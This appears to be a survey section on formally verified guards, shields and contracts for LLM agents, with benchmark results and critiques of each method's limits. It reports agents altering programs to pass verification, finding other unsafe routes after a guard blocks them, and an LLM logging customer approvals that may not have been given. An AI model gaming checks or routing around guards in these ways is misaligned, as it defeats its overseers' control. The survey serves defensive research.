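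Potteiger and colleagues describe two rejections but give no overall rate. In a grid world with locked rooms, the LLM's formula counted the first subtask as complete when a door was open. The environment hides the door's state while the agent stands in the doorway, so the subtask became incomplete again. The LLM added that case to the formula. In a robot-arm task, the block could reach its target before the gripper counted as near, and the LLM fixed this by increasing the permitted distance. Loosening a formula is an easy way to pass such a test, so the search for runs where the formula stays false is important.

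The tests leave a lot uncovered:

- They don't examine the lists of permitted actions, so a list that omits a necessary action would pass. In one robot-arm task, agents without the lists sometimes did better than agents with them.
- They don't establish policy invariance.
- They stop at 25 steps, while an episode in the locked-room task can last 190.
- The symbolic model matches the real rules of the grid worlds but simplifies those of the robot arm.

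The pipeline also accepts a formula if Z3 runs for 15 minutes without finding a counterexample. The slowest test finished in about 8 minutes, but in a larger environment this rule could let unverified formulas through.

The trees helped in training. On the locked-room task, agents with both the rewards and the action lists succeeded at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 70% for agents without the lists.

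### Policies written as network weights

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), an LLM reads a formal model of the environment and a requirement, then writes every weight of a small neural network that serves as the policy. The method uses no rewards or training. The model checker Storm follows the policy through every state it can reach and computes the probability that it meets the requirement, whereas a simulation would only estimate that probability from samples.

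Gross tested two LLMs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on a slippery grid, a taxi that must refuel between jobs, and a simple stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network the pipeline accepted already reached the highest probability any policy can achieve.

A stricter requirement for the taxi showed why the model checker is necessary. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the LLM's first network met this requirement with probability 1. The pipeline then showed the LLM the states in which its network had not chosen an optimal action. The revised network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, up from 37.9%, but its probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The model checker, Storm, detected the failure, and one round of feedback restored the probability to 1.

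A policy can fail completely because of a few wrong actions on the route it takes. Conversely, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both taxi jobs with certainty.

In 24 runs, the final model check rejected only this network. A much simpler check of the answers' shape rejected 40 of the LLMs' 95 answers, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few.

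The result applies only to the model and requirement given to Storm. When Gross gave the taxi policies a third job, four of the six completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check couldn't reveal this because its runs ended after the second job. Users also have to trust the environment model, Storm's numerical calculations and the software that connects Storm to the network. The largest environment model had 16,496 states and the largest network had two layers of 32 neurons, so the method has not been tested at the size of most practical controllers.

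### Agents with a verified fallback

Storm needs a model of everything that affects the policy, which nobody has for an agent that calls an LLM at each step. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a guard around each call. A planning LLM writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and attaches a contract to every model call. When the agent runs, the guard samples up to five answers and returns the first that satisfies the contract. After each rejection, it sends the model the conditions that failed. If all five fail, a fallback program supplies the output.

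Dafny verifies in advance that the fallback always satisfies the contract. Every output of the guarded call therefore satisfies it too, and Dafny can use this to prove that the whole program meets its specification. The proof does not depend on the model's answers, so the system can rewrite the agent, verify the new version and fine-tune the underlying model without losing the guarantee.

One task was to add annotations to a program so that Dafny could verify it. LLMs sometimes get a program verified by changing the program itself, so the contract requires the output to be valid Dafny and identical to the input apart from annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke this rule in 8.1% of cases without the guard and in none with it. The share of programs that passed verification without such changes was 97.0%, up from 86.9% for the best earlier method.

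| Task | What the contract requires | Successful results | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | Only annotations change | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| Writing maths expressions | Valid syntax | 66.0% | 2.1% |
| Retail customer service | Each tool call follows policy | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | Each tool call follows policy | 52.6% | 21.6% |

Banerjee and colleagues found no contract violations in any of these tests. This is expected, because the guard enforces the same contract that defines a violation. Meeting the contract did not ensure success at the task, however. About a third of the maths expressions were well-formed but wrong, and nearly half of the customer-service conversations didn't resolve the request.

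The verifier can also reject an agent before it runs. In 35 tasks that required a formula to fit noisy data and stay within known bounds, the system found a verified program for 33 and returned nothing for the other two. Two earlier methods without such proofs produced formulas that broke the bounds on test data in 31% to 63% of tasks. If Dafny can't complete a proof in time, the system treats the program as unverified. This is safer than the choice Potteiger and colleagues made for Z3.

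Users must supply correct contracts and axioms for the library functions, and checkers that capture the intended rules. They must also trust Dafny's translation of the verified program into Python. The axioms are easy to get wrong. One of the paper's axioms for the data-fitting tasks states that, for every real x ≤ 1, raising the exponent never increases a power of x. This is false for negative numbers, since (−1)² = 1 > (−1)¹ = −1. The paper's example program needs the axiom only for positive x, where it holds, but a verifier that assumes a false axiom may accept a program that breaks its specification. LeanPlan avoids this risk by rejecting any new axiom.

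## Tests and field use of runtime guards

SEVerA requires the whole agent to be a Dafny program. Most LLM agents are a simple loop in which the model reads the conversation, names a tool and its arguments, and receives the result. A guard for such an agent has to inspect each tool call from outside the agent before the call runs.

### Rules as solver queries

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard of this kind called Agent-C. A developer writes the rules in a small language with predicates such as Before and After. One rule allows a shop's customer-service agent to look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The conversation may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C reads this from the shop's database.

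Agent-C keeps a trace of every call, with its arguments, its output and the database values at the time. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and asks the solver Z3 whether

(the trace, including the new call) and (all the rules)

can both hold for some continuation of the run. If the model asks for the order before it has looked up the customer, no continuation can repair the sequence. The formula is unsatisfiable, and Agent-C discards the call.

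With an open-weight model, Agent-C then backs up to the function name and regenerates the call from there. Commercial providers don't release the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C sends their models the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead. It also discards a call if Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, whereas Potteiger and colleagues made the opposite choice.

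Every call Agent-C permits provably keeps the trace consistent with the rules, whichever model proposed it. Consistency requires only that some continuation of the trace satisfy the rules. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every customer file it opens, and another requires a supervisor's approval before closing. When the agent tries to open a file, Z3 can find a continuation in which the supervisor approves and both rules are satisfied, so Agent-C permits the call. If the supervisor never approves, the file stays open. A shield computed for every possible response by the supervisor would have blocked the call. Agent-C marks such a run as having ended in error, and its theorem about complete runs excludes runs marked this way.

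The proof also assumes that no other process changes the database during the run. If a colleague reassigns an order between the check and the call, the agent can break the rule even though its trace is correct.

### What the 100% refers to

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They encoded each domain's written policy as rules, and an LLM played the customer. Conformance is the share of runs that broke no rule. Utility is the share that broke no rule and completed the task.

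| Model and domain | Conformance, no guard | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, no guard | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
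| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

These models date from 2025, and stronger ones would probably break fewer rules without a guard. As with SEVerA, the 100% result follows from the guard's design, so it is evidence about the software rather than the agents.

Utility is more informative, and it rose in every row. But it counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule, so an unguarded agent that changed the right order but skipped a required confirmation scores zero. The figures therefore don't show whether the guard reduced the total number of tasks that agents completed, with or without breaking a rule. Even with the guard, the agents failed more than half of the airline tasks.

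In another 34 tasks, the simulated customer requested something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 76% of the retail tasks among these and caused harm in 29%. With Agent-C, harm fell to zero. However, a run counted as harmful only if it also broke a rule, so zero harm follows automatically from full conformance. A harmful action that no rule covers would have counted as conforming.

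One of the published rules may have such a gap. The retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal version accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it doesn't check whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks that itself, a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the formal rule.

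In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the English policy. Kamath and colleagues tested these rules with one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the ordinary retail tasks. Conformance was 100% and utility 42.1%, the same as with hand-written rules. Claude tended to add checks that the rules for other tools already covered, and the equal utility suggests that these extra checks did no harm here. The conformance figure is informative only if it was measured against the hand-written rules, because a run always conforms to the rules that Agent-C enforces on it. The experiment also included no customers with forbidden requests, who are most likely to expose a missing rule.

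A perfect score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. According to Dantas and colleagues, the rule-based guard AgentSpec eliminated all hazardous actions in tests with embodied agents and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving. But when Kamath and colleagues encoded the τ-bench policies for AgentSpec, the agents it guarded conformed to them in only 65% to 86% of ordinary runs. AgentSpec had the higher utility in one of the six comparisons, the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

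Agents can also get very little useful work done when a guard blocks their unsafe calls. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a guard intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and caution that the evidence comes from a single study.

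Agent-C may avoid much of the loss in utility because, when it refuses a call, it makes the model generate another. In tests with Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, utility was 42.1% when Agent-C backed up within a call and 36.5% when it repeated the whole prompt, with full conformance both times. Agent-C also raised the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### A shield for a walking robot

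A customer-service guard can wait for a solver, but a robot that updates its movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, therefore do the slow computation before the robot starts. An LLM translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode the gait, speed, turn, posture and which feet touch the ground. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any disturbance. A synthesis tool computes a shield in advance from rules such as "on slippery ground, speed is at most 3". At each step the shield only looks up whether the proposed action is allowed and, if it isn't, substitutes another.

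Rodríguez and Sánchez ran four variants of a simulated robot through 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. Unshielded robots committed 495 violations when a person gave the commands and 560 when an LLM planner did. With the shield, there were none. The lookup took about 0.1 milliseconds.

As with Agent-C, the proof predicted the zero violations, and the simulator was a favourable place to test it. The specification assumes that the slope changes by at most 2 units per step, and the simulator's slope obeys the same limit, but a real robot can exceed it by stepping off a kerb. The simulator also had no sensor noise, which Rodríguez and Sánchez name as one of the problems that remain before they can use a physical robot. Some of their example rules are also liveness properties, such as eventually returning to a walk after a disturbance, which no 20-second run can refute.

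In tests with deliberately odd or vague commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield's average intervention rate was 7.05%. If that is a share of all control steps, the shield replaced about 11,000 actions in 160,000 steps, while the unshielded robots committed 123 violations in the same number of steps. One long violation may need many corrections, which could explain part of the difference. The shield may also block a lot of harmless movement.

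The average speed in this test fell from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale from 0 to 15. The rules may require slower walking on slippery ground. But the study did not measure whether the robot did what its user asked, so any loss of useful work is unknown.

Telling the LLM planner why the shield had intervened reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, from an average of 42 to 17, so the shield intervened less often but was still needed.

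### Contracts for tool calls

A guard for an agent depends on other systems behaving as expected. For example, an agent can keep refunds within the authorised limit only if some service supplies the correct limit. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses assume-guarantee contracts, written in a version of LTL for finite runs. Its system, ContrAgent, tracks the assumption about the environment separately from the agent's guarantee.

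Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent rejects the call and returns a message that names the contract. If a tool returns a result that breaks an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the agent and report that the environment broke the assumption. Withholding the result doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

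The main live test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven domains such as banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it left undone.

| Guard | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
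| Second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second LLM was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most of the permitted work. With a weaker agent, the safety of the prompted procedure fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate still fell from 90% to 68%, because a guard can't supply ability that the agent lacks.

The missing 2% all came from the university domain, where, according to Xiao and colleagues, the agent made a permitted change that the benchmark's scoring couldn't distinguish from the forbidden one. SOPBench suits this kind of guard unusually well because it supplies each procedure as a graph of constraints that software can convert into contracts. Few organisations have their rules in that form. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source guard was the starting point for ContrAgent.

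ContrAgent first tests whether any run could satisfy all the contracts together, then checks each contract separately at run time. The two rules for the robot at the junction would pass the first test, but the separate checks would still let the robot enter the left corridor. Preventing this requires a model of where each action leads, which ContrAgent doesn't have.

### A probability instead of a proof

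No solver can decide whether a plan matches what its user meant, or whether a camera has seen the floor correctly. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability, so that they can cover such questions too. The paper argues for a design and reports no experiments.

Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. One layer compares the plan with the request and the policy before the robot observes anything. A second checks the current surroundings, and might find that a room is closed for a medical procedure. A third controls speed and force while the robot moves. They argue that no single layer can do all this, because the information arrives at different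 times. Their argument is more about when the checks happen than how many components there are, since they would count a single program that checks at all three times as three layers.

If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

With a probability of 0.99 for each layer, the bound is 0.97. A proof that every run is safe rules out violations wherever its assumptions hold, whereas a bound of 0.97 allows for 30 unsafe runs in every 1,000 and doesn't identify which ones. The bound also applies to a particular population of tasks, so it can fail when the tasks change, even if every component works as before.

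The simple bound holds however the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues also give what they describe as a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. That formula is wrong when all three can fail at once. Suppose the layers share one LLM and fail together in 10% of runs. Each layer then works with probability 0.9, and each of the three pairs fails together with probability 0.1. The formula gives

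0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1,

which is certain safety for a system that fails one time in ten. Subtracting the probability that all three fail together corrects it to 0.9. The error matters because a shared LLM is a likely cause of simultaneous failure, as Bensalem and colleagues themselves point out.

The probabilities have to be estimated from runs. By the calculation used earlier for reward programs, about 3,000 independent runs without a violation would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the probability of no violation is at least 99.9%. Bensalem and colleagues warn that standard statistics don't directly apply to an agent's steps, because each step depends on what came before. They also point out that a new model requires new estimates from new runs. Agent-C's proof carries over to a new model unchanged, although its utility figures don't.

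Guards that predict risk typically reduce violations without eliminating them. Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard, which learns a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour from recorded runs, reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in tests with household agents. The contracts of Bensalem and colleagues do not limit how much useful work a layer may block.

### What a log has to record

Each of these guards evaluates a record of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a record must contain before a monitor can check rules about past events, and proposes twelve fields for each event.

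| Fields | Example of a rule that needs them |
|---|---|
| timestamp | The user consented within the last 24 hours |
| tool, action, object, recipient | The approval covers this file or this payee |
| approval identifier | Somebody approved this particular payment |
| actor, session identifier | The contact was known before this session |
| source, trust domain | The account number came from the bank's own records |
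| state before, state after | The agent changes only orders that are still pending |

The software that runs an agent has all this information at the moment of each call and could record it with little extra work, but current benchmarks don't include it. Of the three collections of recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues audited, none had real timestamps or a structured record of the system's state. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs in the largest collection, in 6 of 483 in another and in 2 of 571 in the third.

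If the log doesn't record approvals, the rule "no deletion without approval" flags every deletion, so the temporal logic does no more than a list of risky tools would. Adding an approval field wouldn't help with the largest collection, because its users speak only once, at the start, and can't approve what the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, where the conversation continues, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

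Kamath and colleagues added a tool to τ-bench that records the customer's approval, so that Agent-C's rules could require it. The agent calls this tool itself, so an entry in the log shows that the LLM recorded an approval but doesn't prove that the customer gave one. If the LLM misreads a hesitant answer as a yes, the run still counts towards the 100%.

### Missing rules in recorded runs

Tests of runtime guards usually count violations of existing rules. To find missing rules, engineers need records of what agents did, labeled independently of the guard.

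Xiao and colleagues had such records for SOPBench. They replayed 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 unguarded models through the same contracts, which caught 75.1%. To find out whether ContrAgent had misread events, they supplied the correct value for the most influential one, whether the forbidden action had succeeded. Detection rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to rules that the contracts didn't contain. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test, the contracts caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. The live score of 98% came from a different sample of runs and doesn't measure how much of all unsafe behaviour the rules cover.

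The choice of rules can also lower an agent's headline score. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 runs against 37 rules from the written policies, leaving out rules that depend on facts in the database. They counted a task as reliably done only if the agent completed it in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains. Nearly all its violations came from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%. A reader who sees only the 0% can't tell whether the agent endangered customers or broke a rule about message format.

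Human review still matters at this stage. An LLM helped draft the contracts in these experiments, and people inspected them before use. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic drafting to future work. Review can catch a rule that means the wrong thing, but a reviewer who reads only the drafted rules may not notice a missing one.

Using a guard around an LLM agent in production doesn't by itself provide this evidence. Dantas and colleagues report that Meta runs LlamaFirewall in production. This guard combines learned detectors with static analysis of code, so it has no proof of the kind Agent-C has. They report a 90% reduction in successful attacks, but that figure comes from a benchmark. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions the guard missed in Meta's own systems, or how much legitimate work it stopped.
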